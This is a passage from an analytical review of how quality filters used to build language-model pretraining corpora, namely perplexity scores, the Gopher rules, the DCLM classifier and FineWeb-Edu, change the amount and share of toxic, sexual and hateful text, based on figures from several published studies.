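| Low perplexity under a Wikipedia model | Probably passes | Probably fails |
| No listed obscenities | Passes | Passes |

The essay would probably have low perplexity because phrases such as "have never belonged" and "by nature" are ordinary written English. The price list would have high perplexity because words and numbers rarely appear in that order on Wikipedia.

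A few slurs hardly change a page's perplexity, because perplexity is an average over the whole page. Suppose a 300-word essay has a perplexity of 200, and its writer replaces three neutral nouns with slurs to which the model assigns 1/100 of the probability. Ignoring the effect on neighbouring words, the perplexity rises by a factor of 100^(3/300), or about 1.05, to 209. A page that consists mostly of obscene keywords has a high perplexity, because nearly every word on it is improbable.

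### Toxicity and the Gopher rules in Dolma

Soldaini and colleagues tested whether their filters removed the same documents. To detect toxicity, they trained two fastText classifiers on Jigsaw's forum comments, which carry tags such as "toxic", "threat" and "obscene". The "hate" classifier treated every tagged comment as a positive example unless its only tag was "obscene". The "NSFW" (not safe for work) classifier used comments tagged "obscene" as its positive examples, so it targets obscene abuse rather than sexual content in general. Both classifiers score individual sentences, and the pipeline deletes any sentence that scores 0.4 or more and keeps the rest of the page.

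The researchers then sampled documents from each perplexity bucket and calculated the correlations between filters. They counted a document as flagged if a filter had marked any part of it. Soldaini and colleagues give these values for toxicity:

| Perplexity bucket | Documents (millions) | Toxicity and Gopher rules | Toxicity and duplication | Toxicity and personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
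| High quality | 24 | −0.087 | 0.036 | 0.020 |
| Medium quality | 20 | −0.091 | 0.052 | 0.018 |
| Low quality | 43 | −0.051 | −0.012 | 0.044 |

They call the correlations "generally low" and conclude that the filters are not redundant. They attribute the small positive correlation between toxicity and personal information to hate speech often being directed at people. But the correlation between toxicity and the Gopher rules is negative, and it is stronger than the one with personal information in every bucket. Taken at face value, this means the rules discarded a smaller fraction of toxic documents than of other documents.

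As before, phi alone doesn't give the size of that difference. Suppose the rules discard 30% of documents. If the toxicity classifier flags 20%, a phi of −0.087 means that the rules discard 22% of toxic documents, and filtering raises the toxic share from 20% to 22.3%. If the classifier flags 2%, the same phi means that the rules discard 2% of toxic documents, and the toxic share rises from 2% to 2.8%. So a "generally low" correlation could mean that the rules barely affect the toxic share or that they raise it by two-fifths.

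Page length may also explain the negative correlation. One bad sentence is enough for the classifier to flag a document, so it flags long documents more often, while the Gopher rules discard pages of fewer than 50 words. Together, these would produce a negative correlation even if the rules treated toxic and harmless pages of the same length identically. The result is therefore weak evidence that the rules favour toxic pages. It is better evidence that the rules don't remove most toxic pages, although a strong enough length effect could hide some real overlap.

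The comparison leaves out perplexity and Dolma's punctuation rule, which removed more text than all the Gopher rules combined. The researchers compared toxicity with the rules separately within each quality bucket, so their figures don't show whether the low-quality bucket contained more toxic documents than the high-quality one.

The rules can't replace the perplexity filter either, because the two measure different things. After the rules had run, the three buckets held 22.8%, 26.2% and 51.0% of the remaining documents, almost the same proportions as before. If the rules had mainly removed documents that the perplexity model rated as low quality, the low-quality bucket's share would have shrunk. This result surprised Soldaini and colleagues, who suggest that the two kinds of filter detect unrelated signals.

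### How the losses add up

Because the filters overlapped little, the Dolma team lost a lot of text. Besides the threshold of 0.4, they tried thresholds that were thousandths of that value, to catch even slightly toxic sentences. They went that low because most sentences score close to 0 or 1, so any threshold between about 0.1 and 0.9 gives a similar result.

| Classifier | Characters removed at 0.4 | Characters removed at the very low threshold |
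|---|---|---|
| Hate | 7.3% | 34.9% |
| NSFW | 5.5% | 29.1% |

At the very low thresholds, the classifiers probably removed a lot of ordinary text that faintly resembled abusive comments, since it is hard to believe that a third of the sentences on the web are hateful.

If the quality rules had already marked the same text, the toxicity filters would have removed almost nothing more. If the filters are independent, the fractions of text they keep multiply, so the Gopher and punctuation rules would leave 65.5% of the characters, adding the toxicity filters at a threshold of 0.4 would leave 57%, and adding them at the very low thresholds instead would leave 30%. The actual figures will differ, since the two toxicity classifiers probably overlap. The team needed at least two trillion tokens and chose 0.4 because the lower thresholds would have left too few. For future versions, they planned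 to start with more of Common Crawl and filter it more strictly.

### Harm rates in raw and cleaned corpora

Comparing raw web pages with corpora that developers have already cleaned gives another view of rule-based filtering. As well as the FineWeb pages described earlier, Mendu and colleagues had GPT-4o label a million pages from Common Crawl and a million from C4:

| Category | Common Crawl | C4 | FineWeb |
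|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic: hate and violence | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Toxic: ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Toxic: sexual | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: illegal activity | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Toxic: self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| All Toxic pages | 4.1% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| All Topical pages | 3.4% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

C4's Toxic share is about half that of the raw crawl, while FineWeb's is almost the same as the raw crawl's. The share of sexual pages fell sharply in both cleaned corpora, and those that remained were milder, with more racy descriptions of people and less outright pornography. The other four categories together make up about 2.1% of Common Crawl, 1.9% of C4 and 3.4% of FineWeb, counting a page twice if it belongs to two categories. Cleaning therefore seems to have done little to reduce the share of other harmful pages, which is higher in FineWeb than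 in the raw crawl.

Even the fall in sexual content may be due to C4's bad-word list and FineWeb's blocklist rather than to rules about form. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) puts the toxic share of C4 at 0.6%, while an earlier study reported 4.3% for another corpus. The bad-word list is an obvious candidate to explain C4's low figure too.

The accuracy of the labels matters because some of the differences are small. Mendu and colleagues tested their GPT-4o instructions on 491 web pages that two experts had labelled by hand. For Toxic pages overall, precision was 0.87 and recall was 0.79. Perspective API had a similar precision of 0.80 on the same pages but a recall of only 0.51.

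GPT-4o did best on sexual content, with precision of 0.89 and recall of 0.87, so the fall in that category is probably real. For hate and violence the figures were 0.73 and 0.61, mainly because the model had trouble with pages that report a hateful incident without endorsing it. A change from 0.2% to 0.3% in that category means very little.

Such errors would also affect FineWeb more than Common Crawl, because FineWeb has three times as many Topical pages. If GPT-4o mistook one Topical page in ten for a Toxic one, that would add about 1.2 percentage points to FineWeb's Toxic share and 0.4 to Common Crawl's. That could explain more than half of FineWeb's apparent increase in non-sexual harm.

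Mendu and colleagues also trained a smaller model, HarmFormer, on 253,000 of the labelled pages so that developers could filter whole corpora with less compute. Its F1 score for Toxic pages, which measures agreement with GPT-4o rather than human readers, was 0.85. The score was 0.51 for hate and violence. A developer who used HarmFormer to check a quality filter would get the least reliable results for well-written hateful text, which is the text most likely to pass the filter.

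The three samples come from different crawls, and C4 and FineWeb were deduplicated as well as filtered, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rules. It does show that a corpus can go through extensive rule-based cleaning and still have roughly the same share of harmful pages as the raw web.

### Where sexual and hateful pages fall on the perplexity scale

Luccioni and Viviano (2021) tested perplexity more directly in *What's in the Box?*. They took a random 1% of the files in a Common Crawl release from late 2020, which left 5.8 million pages after language filtering. They calculated each page's perplexity by the CCNet method and divided the pages into three equal groups.

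To find sexual content, they counted words from a list they drew from adult websites. For hate speech they used three detectors: a word list from the Hatebase database, a simple classifier called HateSonar, and DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts. The last column below, calculated from their percentages, gives the fraction of flagged pages that a developer would remove by discarding the worst third of pages by perplexity. It would be 33% if perplexity were unrelated to the flag.

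| Flag | All pages | Best third | Worst third | Flagged pages in the worst third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more sexual words | 2.36% | 1.81% | 3.97% | 56% |
| 3 or more sexual words | 1.36% | 0.42% | 3.11% | 76% |
| 10 or more sexual words | 0.73% | 0.08% | 1.98% | 90% |
| 3 or more hate words | 6.38% | 6.19% | 8.26% | 43% |
| 10 or more hate words | 1.16% | 1.17% | 1.70% | 49% |
| HateSonar | 4.02% | 3.47% | 5.09% | 42% |
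| DELIMIT | 5.24% | 5.77% | 5.66% | 36% |

Discarding the third of pages with the worst perplexity scores would remove 90% of the pages with ten or more sexual words. Keeping only the best third would cut the share of such pages in the corpus from 0.73% to 0.08%.

Perplexity filtering is much less effective against hate speech. Discarding the worst third of pages would remove between 36% and 49% of the hateful ones, depending on the detector, which is only somewhat better than chance. Keeping just the best third would leave the share of pages with ten or more hate words unchanged and raise the share flagged by DELIMIT from 5.24% to 5.77%. The DELIMIT results may even overstate how well perplexity filtering removes hate speech, because many of the pages it flagged were pornography that described violence against particular ethnic groups.

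Pages with just one or two sexual words show the opposite pattern from pages with many. They make up 1.39% of the best third and 0.86% of the worst, calculated by subtracting one row of the table from another. Many are probably health advice, news or fiction. Because they are more common among well-written pages, a detector that flags a page for a single word will make a perplexity filter look worse at removing pornography than it is. A detector that requires ten words will make the filter look better than it is, because it selects pages packed with keywords, and the keywords themselves raise perplexity. Well-written erotica could be missed by both the word count and the filter.

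Luccioni and Viviano also report that perplexity had low correlations with all their detectors, which is compatible with their own best result. Discarding the worst third of pages removes nine-tenths of those with ten or more sexual words, yet the phi coefficient between being discarded and having that many sexual words is only about 0.10.

Later work sometimes cites the study too broadly. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites it for the claim that harmful content persists after perplexity filtering. The rates it mentions, 2–6% for hate speech and about 2% for sexual content, are approximately the rates before filtering. The claim holds for hate speech, which is about as common in the best third, but it is misleading for explicit pages, which almost disappear there.

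Perplexity filtering also removes harmless text, which the table doesn't show. Luccioni and Viviano note that CCNet's creators chose not to delete high-perplexity pages from their own training data because some could still be useful. A developer who discards the worst third of the corpus to remove explicit pages loses a great deal of harmless text, since only about one page in fifty in that third contains ten or more sexual words.

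### A perplexity model trained on adult pages

Perplexity measures how closely a text resembles a model's training data, which need not be Wikipedia. Jansen and colleagues instead trained an n-gram model on pages that the OSCAR corpus had labelled as adult content. Adult pages should have low perplexity under this model and other pages high perplexity, so the researchers flagged every page below a threshold.

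They chose the threshold by trying many values on a validation set of adult and harmless pages. With 2,634 adult pages for training, the best threshold was a perplexity of 2,906, which gave an F1 score of 78.4%. With 23,702 training pages, the adult and harmless pages hardly overlapped in perplexity. The best threshold fell to 13.51, and F1 rose to 99.97%. On a separate test set, thresholds of 4.22, 5.31 and 13.51 gave F1 scores of 94%, 98% and 99%. The method took about 50 seconds to process a gigabyte of text.

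These scores probably would not hold for the web in general. A threshold of 13.51 could separate the two groups almost perfectly only if the model found nearly every adult page as easy to predict as a choice among fewer than 14 words. An n-gram model can rarely predict new text that well. The most likely explanation is that many of the adult pages were near-copies of pages in the training data, as template-based spam tends to be. Also, the harmless pages again came from curated sources, not the ordinary web.

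A harder test used two further gigabytes of OSCAR. One file had supplied some of the training pages, and the other had played no part in training or testing. The researchers compared the model's flags at the 13.51 threshold with OSCAR's existing labels:

| | File used in training | Unseen file |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the file | 119,325 | 119,280 |
| Pages OSCAR had labelled | 28 | 31 |
| Labelled pages the model flagged | 28 | 4 |
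| Unlabelled pages the model flagged | 1,187 | 1,225 |

The columns for false positives and false negatives in the paper's table appear to be swapped. The reading above switches them back, because only that order agrees with the accompanying text and the overall flag rate of about 1%.

The model found every labelled page in the familiar file, but only 4 of 31 (13%) in the unseen file. Jansen and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the particular kinds of adult content in the first 900 files of the corpus, where all its training pages came from. They propose training on all the labelled pages instead.

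They treat the unlabelled pages the model flagged as newly discovered harmful text, and consider 1% a realistic rate. OSCAR's labels are incomplete, so some of those pages may well be harmful. But the model flagged nearly the same fraction of both files, 1.02% and 1.03%, even though it recognised all the labelled pages in one and very few in the other. That would be an odd coincidence if its flags mostly marked adult content. Many of the flagged pages could instead be repetitive boilerplate, which almost any model can predict easily. Reading about a hundred of the 1,225 pages would probably be enough to find out.

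## Classifiers trained on reference texts

A reference-similarity classifier learns from both reference texts and ordinary web pages, whereas a perplexity filter learns only from examples of good text. The classifier's score reflects whatever distinguishes the two sets, so a swear word lowers a page's score only if it is rarer in the reference texts than on the web.

### How developers build one

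Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, describe a widely used classifier of this kind, usually called DCLM after the project's initials. They began with 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, applied rules and removed duplicates. The classifier came last:

1. They collected 200,000 texts that they considered good and labelled them positive.
2. They took 200,000 random web pages that had already passed the rules and labelled them negative.
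3. They trained fastText to tell the two groups apart. It learns a list of numbers for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, averages these over the page, and converts the average into a probability that the page belongs to the positive group.
4. They gave every page in the pool this probability as its quality score.
5. They ranked the pages and kept the top 10%.

Nobody has judged the random pages to be bad, and many are good, so the classifier learns only to distinguish the reference texts from ordinary pages. It can also pick up accidental differences between the two groups. When Li, Fang and colleagues tried Wikipedia as the positive group, they first deleted the headings "See Also" and "References". At least one of these appeared in 90% of articles, so the classifier could have learned to identify Wikipedia by the headings alone.

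The researchers chose the reference texts and the 10% cut-off because models trained on the result did best on a set of 22 benchmark tasks. They also tested AskLLM, in which a language model classifies each page as suitable or unsuitable for training. One criterion in its prompt was whether the page was free from harmful content, and no other filter in the comparison had an explicit instruction about harm. Models trained on AskLLM's selection averaged 28.6 on the benchmarks, compared with 30.2 for fastText and 27.5 without either filter. The benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, and removing abuse does not directly raise a filter's score.

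### What the score separates

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *The Data-Quality Illusion*, which they later retitled *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what these scores mean. If a classifier is ideal and sees equal numbers of reference texts and web pages, its score for a page x is

score(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of drawing that page from the reference texts and p_web(x) is the probability of drawing it from the web. Only the ratio of the two matters. A page that is equally likely in both scores 0.5, and a page that is ten times likelier among the reference texts scores 0.91.

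A page can therefore rank high without being typical of the reference texts. Suppose one page has a probability of one in a billion among the reference texts and one in ten billion on the web, while another has a probability of one in a million in both. The second page is a thousand times more typical of the reference texts, but the classifier ranks it lower because pages like it are just as common on the web.

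Nait Saada and colleagues tested whether these classifiers help by selecting pages that resemble their reference texts. They trained small models on the top-scoring pages of a web corpus, using several different reference sets. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. If resemblance to the reference texts explained this, the models should also have become better at predicting those texts. With every reference set except the science questions themselves, these predictions improved at first and then got worse as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filtering made them worse than no filtering did. The researchers conclude that these classifiers help mainly by removing pages typical of the web.

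The paper did not measure toxicity, but its formula allows some predictions. Shops, listings and company pages are typical of the web, while toxic pages make up only a few per cent of it. Removing typical pages does not target toxic ones, so the filter's effect on toxic text depends on how much of it the reference set contains. If toxic text makes up 4% of the web sample and 0.1% of the reference set, the ratio of its share in the reference set to its share in the web sample is 0.025, and an ideal classifier would rank most toxic pages very low. If it makes up 4% of both, the ratio is 1, and toxicity by itself doesn't affect the score.

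Real classifiers also have to recognise the toxic text, and fastText's averaging makes this harder. Three scattered slurs on a 300-word page affect three of the 300 words and six of the 299 pairs of neighbouring words, or 1.5% of what fastText averages. A page made up mostly of obscenities is easy to recognise, but a few abusive sentences in a long article will barely change its score. Politely worded hatred may contain no telltale words.

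### Novels, encyclopaedias and simple explanations

Longpre and colleagues list the reference texts behind several well-known models. The last three columns below are predictions based on those texts, not measurements.

| Filter | Reference texts | Profane text | Conversational text | Hostile text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users linked to | Small penalty | Mixed | Small penalty if well written |
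| PaLM and GLaM | Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites | Small penalty if it reads like fiction | Low scores, except for dialogue in the style of a novel | Small penalty if it reads like an article |
| DCLM | AI-written answers to instructions, and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations | Larger penalty | High scores if it explains something | Penalty for insults, but perhaps not for hostile explanations |

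The books are the main reason to expect leniency towards swearing. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) scored 100,000 random sentences from BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 books, using Perspective API, which flagged 9.1% of them. Wikipedia has the opposite influence, since its text had half the average profanity of the Pile in Longpre and colleagues' measurements. A classifier trained on both will probably treat swearing in narrative prose quite differently from swearing in a comment thread, although one that only counts words can't fully separate the two.

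Half of DCLM's reference texts come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by AI models such as GPT-4. The other half come from r/ExplainLikeImFive, where Reddit users ask for simple explanations. Li, Fang and colleagues paired each question with its highest-voted answer and kept only pairs whose answer scored at least 5. The reference texts include no books or encyclopaedia articles. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the mixture as mostly instructions and questions with answers, on a wide range of topics.

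DCLM's classifier favors pages that resemble GPT-4's output or popular answers on an explanation forum. GPT-4's output rarely contains profanity unless a user requests it, and the forum answers are usually civil, so profane pages should score low. Informal writing that addresses the reader as "you" should score higher than it would with a classifier trained on Wikipedia. If so, DCLM's classifier filters out crude abuse better than the older classifiers did.

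A page's format seems to affect its score a great deal. *Gaperon* (2025) mixed 35 benchmark documents into 99,965 pages from FineWeb and ranked them all with several quality filters. DCLM's classifier placed every sample from two of the benchmarks, one of exam questions and one of school maths problems, in the top 5%. When all documents of some type rank that high, keeping only the top 5% makes the type 20 times as common in the corpus. The same would happen to harmful text written as a question and a clear answer, such as an explanation of how to launder money or why some ethnic group is supposedly inferior, if it also ranked that high, but whether it does is a guess.

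The classifier also gives very low scores to some good writing. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports an experiment with the same reference texts as DCLM, in which many well-written, informative pages received a probability of 0%. It suggests that the classifier had learned to treat news articles, and other text not in question-and-answer form, as low quality. We would expect this from the ratio, because the web sample contains a lot of news. The invented essay about newcomers from across the river would probably pass a perplexity filter, but it might fail here simply because it is an essay.

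A bias against news would also distort any measurement of overlap. Toxicity detectors flag some news reports about violence, so a classifier that discarded most news would appear to remove toxic text.

### Web pages chosen by Reddit votes

The Reddit links in GPT-3's reference set are from WebText, which OpenAI had built to train the earlier GPT-2. Reddit votes served as a cheap form of human quality control. OpenWebText is a public imitation, made up of English pages longer than 128 tokens that users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. Each corpus has about 8 million documents. Gehman and colleagues scored both with Perspective API and counted a document as flagged at 0.5 or higher:

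| Perspective score | OpenWebText | WebText |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Sexual content | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| Identity attack | 5.5% | 5.0% |
| Threat | 5.5% | 4.2% |

The share of toxic text in WebText is twice that in OpenWebText on the main toxicity score, even though OpenAI had blocked links from sexually explicit and offensive forums. But OpenWebText is worse on the scores for threats and identity attacks.

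Votes are a poor safeguard because they come from each forum's own members. Gehman and colleagues traced at least 212,000 OpenWebText documents to forums that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted but not closed). They also found that GPT-2's training data included at least 4,000 documents posted to r/WhiteRights, a forum Reddit later banned, where a page could reach a score of 3 with votes from a few white nationalists. Documents from banned and quarantined forums were toxic more often than others, and so were articles from news sites with poor ratings for factual accuracy.

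A substantial amount of toxic text survived the voting, but these figures don't show whether the voting removed any, because there are no figures for pages that scored below 3. Gehman and colleagues compare their results with an earlier estimate that 0.1% to 3% of online content is abusive, but that estimate came from a study of Twitter, so it doesn't show how much toxic text the voting removed.

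The toxic documents in WebText then became examples of good writing for GPT-3's classifier. Perspective flagged 4.3% of WebText documents, close to the 4.1% of raw Common Crawl pages that GPT-4o labelled as Toxic for Mendu and colleagues. The two detectors use different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. But if the true shares are similar, training on this part of the reference set did almost nothing to lower the classifier's scores for toxic pages.

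### Toxicity and quality scores in C4 and the Pile

Longpre and colleagues measured the relationship directly by scoring documents in C4 and the Pile for toxicity with Perspective API and for quality with the classifier Google had used for PaLM and GLaM, a simple model based only on which words a document contains. They used a version of C4 made without the bad-word rule, which would have removed profane pages before scoring. Their quality scores ran from 0 for the best to 1 for the worst, but the scale is reversed here so that higher scores mean better quality.

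Documents with high toxicity had higher quality scores than documents with low toxicity. They also differed from the average document in other ways:

| High-toxicity documents, as a multiple of the corpus average | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Profanity | 5.0 | 4.4 |
| Sexually explicit content | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Toxicity | 3.6 | 3.5 |

When the researchers grouped documents by quality instead, high- and low-quality documents differed very little in profanity, toxicity or sexual content. This grouping is more useful to a developer because it compares what a filter would keep with what it would discard. Taken at face value, the result means that filtering with this classifier barely changes the proportion of toxic text.

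However, average scores can hide a moderate drop in the share of toxic documents. Suppose that 4% of documents have a toxicity score of 0.7 and the rest have 0.1, and that a filter keeps half of all documents but only 40% of the toxic ones. The toxic share falls by a fifth, from 4% to 3.2%. But the average toxicity score is 0.119 for the kept documents and 0.129 for the discarded ones, a gap of only 7%, which would be easy to miss on a bar chart. The results of Longpre and colleagues therefore rule out a filter that removes nearly all toxic text, but not a filter that removes some of it disproportionately.

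They suggest that the Pile's books, which are very long and score high for both toxicity and quality, explain part of the pattern. Medical papers, other academic writing and computer code scored low on quality, although they presumably contain little abuse. A developer who filtered the whole Pile with this classifier would keep novels and discard medical papers, which alone could raise the share of toxic text.

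Books can't be the whole explanation, because C4 contains only web pages and shows the same pattern. Some of those pages may be short stories or book excerpts, but the classifier must also give high scores to other kinds of toxic text. In versions of C4 from 2013 to 2022, average quality fell and toxicity fell slightly too, which is further evidence against a simple link between toxicity and low quality.

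Toxic and low-quality documents do have personal information in common, at least in the Pile. High-toxicity documents there were 1.4 to 1.9 times as likely as the average document to contain various personal details, but this pattern did not hold in C4. High-quality documents contained more names but fewer email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses, as one would expect if the classifier gives biographies higher scores than contact pages.

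### Does the result hold for raw Common Crawl?

Length alone could produce much of this relationship, since detectors tend to flag long documents and high-quality documents were 1.2 to 1.3 times as long as average. Among documents of the same length, toxicity and quality could be unrelated or even negatively related. Perspective also flagged a suspiciously large amount of text. Longpre and colleagues lost 24% of their training data when they removed every C4 document that scored above 0.5. If that percentage refers to the amount of text, and flagged documents were about 2.5 times as long as average, they made up roughly 10% of documents, which is still more than twice the share in WebText at the same threshold. Perspective may have flagged long documents because of short passages in them.

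The effect of length matters more for explaining the result than for using it, because the model trains on an abusive passage whether the filter kept the article for its length or its style. The effect is a more serious problem if the long documents were wrongly flagged as toxic.

Perspective's errors could make the relationship look stronger than it is. Its developers trained it on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, not on whole web pages or books. It still has some value on longer text: Gehman and colleagues judged 100 OpenWebText documents and agreed with Perspective on 88% of them. But *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) reports that existing toxicity classifiers gave very high scores to Bible passages and badly scanned documents, including a text about taking a census that scored 0.99. The Pile contains many books published before 1919. If Perspective makes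 the same mistake, it will flag some of them for their archaic language, and the quality classifier will rate them highly because they are books. This is a good reason to doubt the results for the Pile, but it matters much less for Common Crawl, where old books are rare.

For raw Common Crawl, the most important objection is that both corpora had already gone through cleaning. C4's rules had removed pages with few proper sentences, and the makers of the Pile had left out some sources because they were too toxic or explicit. Much of the text that is both toxic and badly written was therefore missing from the start. This can reverse the apparent relationship, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a million raw pages include 30,000 pages of pornographic keywords and 10,000 pages of toxic prose. A classifier keeps 1% of the keyword pages, 15% of the toxic prose and 10% of all pages:

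| | Raw crawl | After rules remove 95% of the keyword pages |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic pages | 40,000 | 11,500 |
| Toxic pages the classifier keeps | 1,800 | 1,515 |
| Retention rate of toxic pages | 4.5% | 13.2% |
| Overall retention rate | 10.0% | 10.3% |

The classifier keeps toxic pages at less than half the overall rate on the raw crawl, but at a higher rate than other pages on the cleaned corpus. Luccioni and Viviano's results suggest that the raw web contains many pages that are both toxic and low-quality, since most pages full of sexual words had poor perplexity scores. Longpre and colleagues' results therefore don't justify concluding that low-quality pages on the raw web are no more toxic than high-quality ones.

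Developers usually apply rules and remove duplicates before running these classifiers, though, as the DCLM team did. A cleaned corpus such as C4 is therefore a better test than raw pages of what the classifier adds to a pipeline, and on such a corpus it seems to add very little.

PaLM's classifier is also out of date, which limits its relevance for both raw and cleaned text. When Li, Fang and colleagues compared reference sets, a classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages led to an average benchmark score of 37.5, compared with 41.0 for one trained on DCLM's instructions and explanations. Developers who choose filters by benchmark results therefore have good reason to drop the books. Books are a likely source of the leniency towards profanity, so results for PaLM's classifier may not apply to newer classifiers.

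### The missing measurement for DCLM

A limited search found no published toxicity figures for the pages that DCLM's classifier keeps and discards. Li, Fang and colleagues tested a model trained on the filtered corpus for toxicity. Because it behaved much like other models of its size, they concluded that the corpus contains about as much toxicity as other training sets. The inference is weak because a model's output also depends on the prompts and the training method. The test also provides no evidence about the discarded pages.

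The measurement would take fairly little work, since the team has published its pool of web pages, its filtered corpus and its tools. If researchers sampled 10,000 kept pages and 10,000 discarded ones, and around 4% of each were flagged, the random error on each share would be about 0.4 percentage points. They would have to draw both samples from pages that had already passed the rules, or they would count spam removed by the rules as removed by the classifier. They would also have to check some of the flags by hand, and compare harmful pages in question-and-answer form with those in other forms.

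## Educational-value scores

Developers of an educational-value classifier write instructions telling a large language model what to look for, whereas developers of a reference-similarity classifier choose example texts. Anyone can read the instructions used for FineWeb-Edu, and they do not mention harm. The FineWeb-Edu filter also discards so much text that the number of toxic pages would fall steeply even if its scores were unrelated to toxicity.

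### From a prompt to FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb-Edu in four steps:

1. They asked Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to rate 460,000 random FineWeb pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, with a short justification for each rating.
2. They trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these ratings and used the other 50,000 to test it. The classifier was a linear regression that predicted Llama's rating from the output of an existing embedding model.
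3. They ran the classifier on all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, which took 6,000 hours of GPU time, and rounded each score to a whole number.
4. They kept the pages with a rounded score of 3 or more.

They chose 3 as the cut-off because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and performance on other benchmarks. The filter kept 1.3 trillion tokens, or 8.7% of FineWeb. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, ran the same classifier on 10,000 text samples from each FineWeb release since 2015. On average, 8.3% of tokens scored 3 or more in releases before 2022, and 9.7% in releases since then.

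The prompt tells Llama to add up points, one for each criterion a page meets:

| Point | Criterion, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives some basic information on educational topics, even if mixed with advertisements |
| 2 | Covers matters relevant to education, even if superficially or incoherently |
| 3 | Is appropriate for educational use and coherently introduces key concepts from school curricula |
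| 4 | Is highly useful up to grade-school level and clearly written, like a textbook chapter |
| 5 | Is outstanding for teaching, with detailed reasoning and nothing non-educational or complex |

Only the first three criteria affect whether a page enters FineWeb-Edu, and none of them mentions abuse, sex, violence or crime. Points only accumulate under the prompt, so Llama can't deduct one for a slur. The closest thing to a penalty is the fifth criterion's ban on non-educational content, but a page can qualify without that point. Llama might withhold the third point from pornography because it isn't "appropriate for educational use", but the prompt has no explicit instruction to do so.

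Penedo and colleagues focused on younger pupils to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so this choice had nothing to do with safety either. It probably removes a lot of toxic text anyway, because insults, pornography and advice on selling drugs don't introduce concepts from school curricula. The invented essay about newcomers from across the river would probably fail for the same reason.

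However, most harmless pages don't teach school subjects either. A price list, a hotel review and a football match report would all probably score below 3.

When Li and colleagues built CuraWeb, they scored web pages separately for several kinds of quality. Educational value was only weakly correlated with writing quality (0.17) and coherence (0.18), while writing quality and coherence were more strongly correlated with each other (0.69). CuraWeb's definition of educational value differs from FineWeb-Edu's, but both concern what a page teaches. If an educational filter removes toxic text, it probably does so mostly because of the text's subject and purpose rather than how well it is written.

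### How the cut affects the amount and share of toxic text

GPT-4o labelled 3.9% of FineWeb pages as Toxic for Mendu and colleagues. If the same percentage applied to tokens, FineWeb would contain 585 billion toxic tokens. The table shows how many would be left in FineWeb-Edu, depending on the retention rate of toxic text:

| Retention rate of toxic text | Toxic tokens left (billions) | Toxic text removed | Toxic share after |
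|---|---|---|---|
| 13.0% (1.5 times the overall rate) | 76 | 87.0% | 5.9% |
| 8.7% (the overall rate) | 51 | 91.3% | 3.9% |
| 4.3% (half the overall rate) | 25 | 95.7% | 2.0% |
| 0.87% (a tenth of the overall rate) | 5 | 99.1% | 0.4% |

The filter removes at least 87% of toxic text in every row, including the one where the toxic share rises by half.

The share of toxic text usually matters more than the amount, because developers tend to decide in advance how much text to train on. Penedo and colleagues, for instance, compared corpora by training models on 350 billion tokens from each. If the filter kept the same fraction of toxic text as of all text, 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu would include about 14 billion toxic tokens, the same as 350 billion tokens of FineWeb. The smaller total of toxic text in FineWeb-Edu would help only developers who trained on less text because of the filtering.

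A strict cut-off also magnifies the effect of small differences in average score. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and toxic pages score half a standard deviation lower than other pages on average. A filter that kept the top half of all pages would keep 31% of toxic pages, and the toxic share would fall from 3.9% to 2.4%. A filter that kept only the top 8.7% would keep about 3% of toxic pages, and the toxic share would fall to 1.4%.

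Conversely, if some kind of harmful text scores higher than average, filtering makes it more common. If it scored half a standard deviation higher, it would become 2.2 times as common after the strict filter and 1.4 times as common after the lenient one. FineWeb-Edu could therefore be unusually good at removing crude abuse but unusually bad at removing harmful text that reads like a lesson.

The small classifier kept some pages that Llama would have rated below the cut-off of 3. Its F1 score against Llama's ratings at that cut-off was 82%. If this means that 18% of the kept pages were wrongly kept, and if those pages were as toxic as FineWeb in general, they would make about 0.7% of FineWeb-Edu toxic, even if Llama rated every toxic page below 3. Their real contribution is probably smaller, because Llama is likely to have given most of them 2 points, just below the cut-off.

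### Indirect evidence from FineWeb-Edu

In the FineWeb datasheet, Penedo and colleagues acknowledge that a significant number of the dataset's documents could be considered toxic or harmful. The only measure they list against such documents is blocking web addresses, which they did long before applying the educational filter.

The FineWeb paper's bias analysis compares FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu, but it covers word associations rather than toxicity. The analysis sampled about 10 billion tokens from each corpus to find words that were unusually common in documents mentioning a particular gender, religion or age group. In FineWeb, the words for religions often appeared with online dating terms, as in "christian dating" and "jewish singles". In FineWeb-Edu, the associations had less to do with intimacy and more with history and health, such as "man" with "king" and "war", and "woman" with "pregnancy"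 and "cancer".

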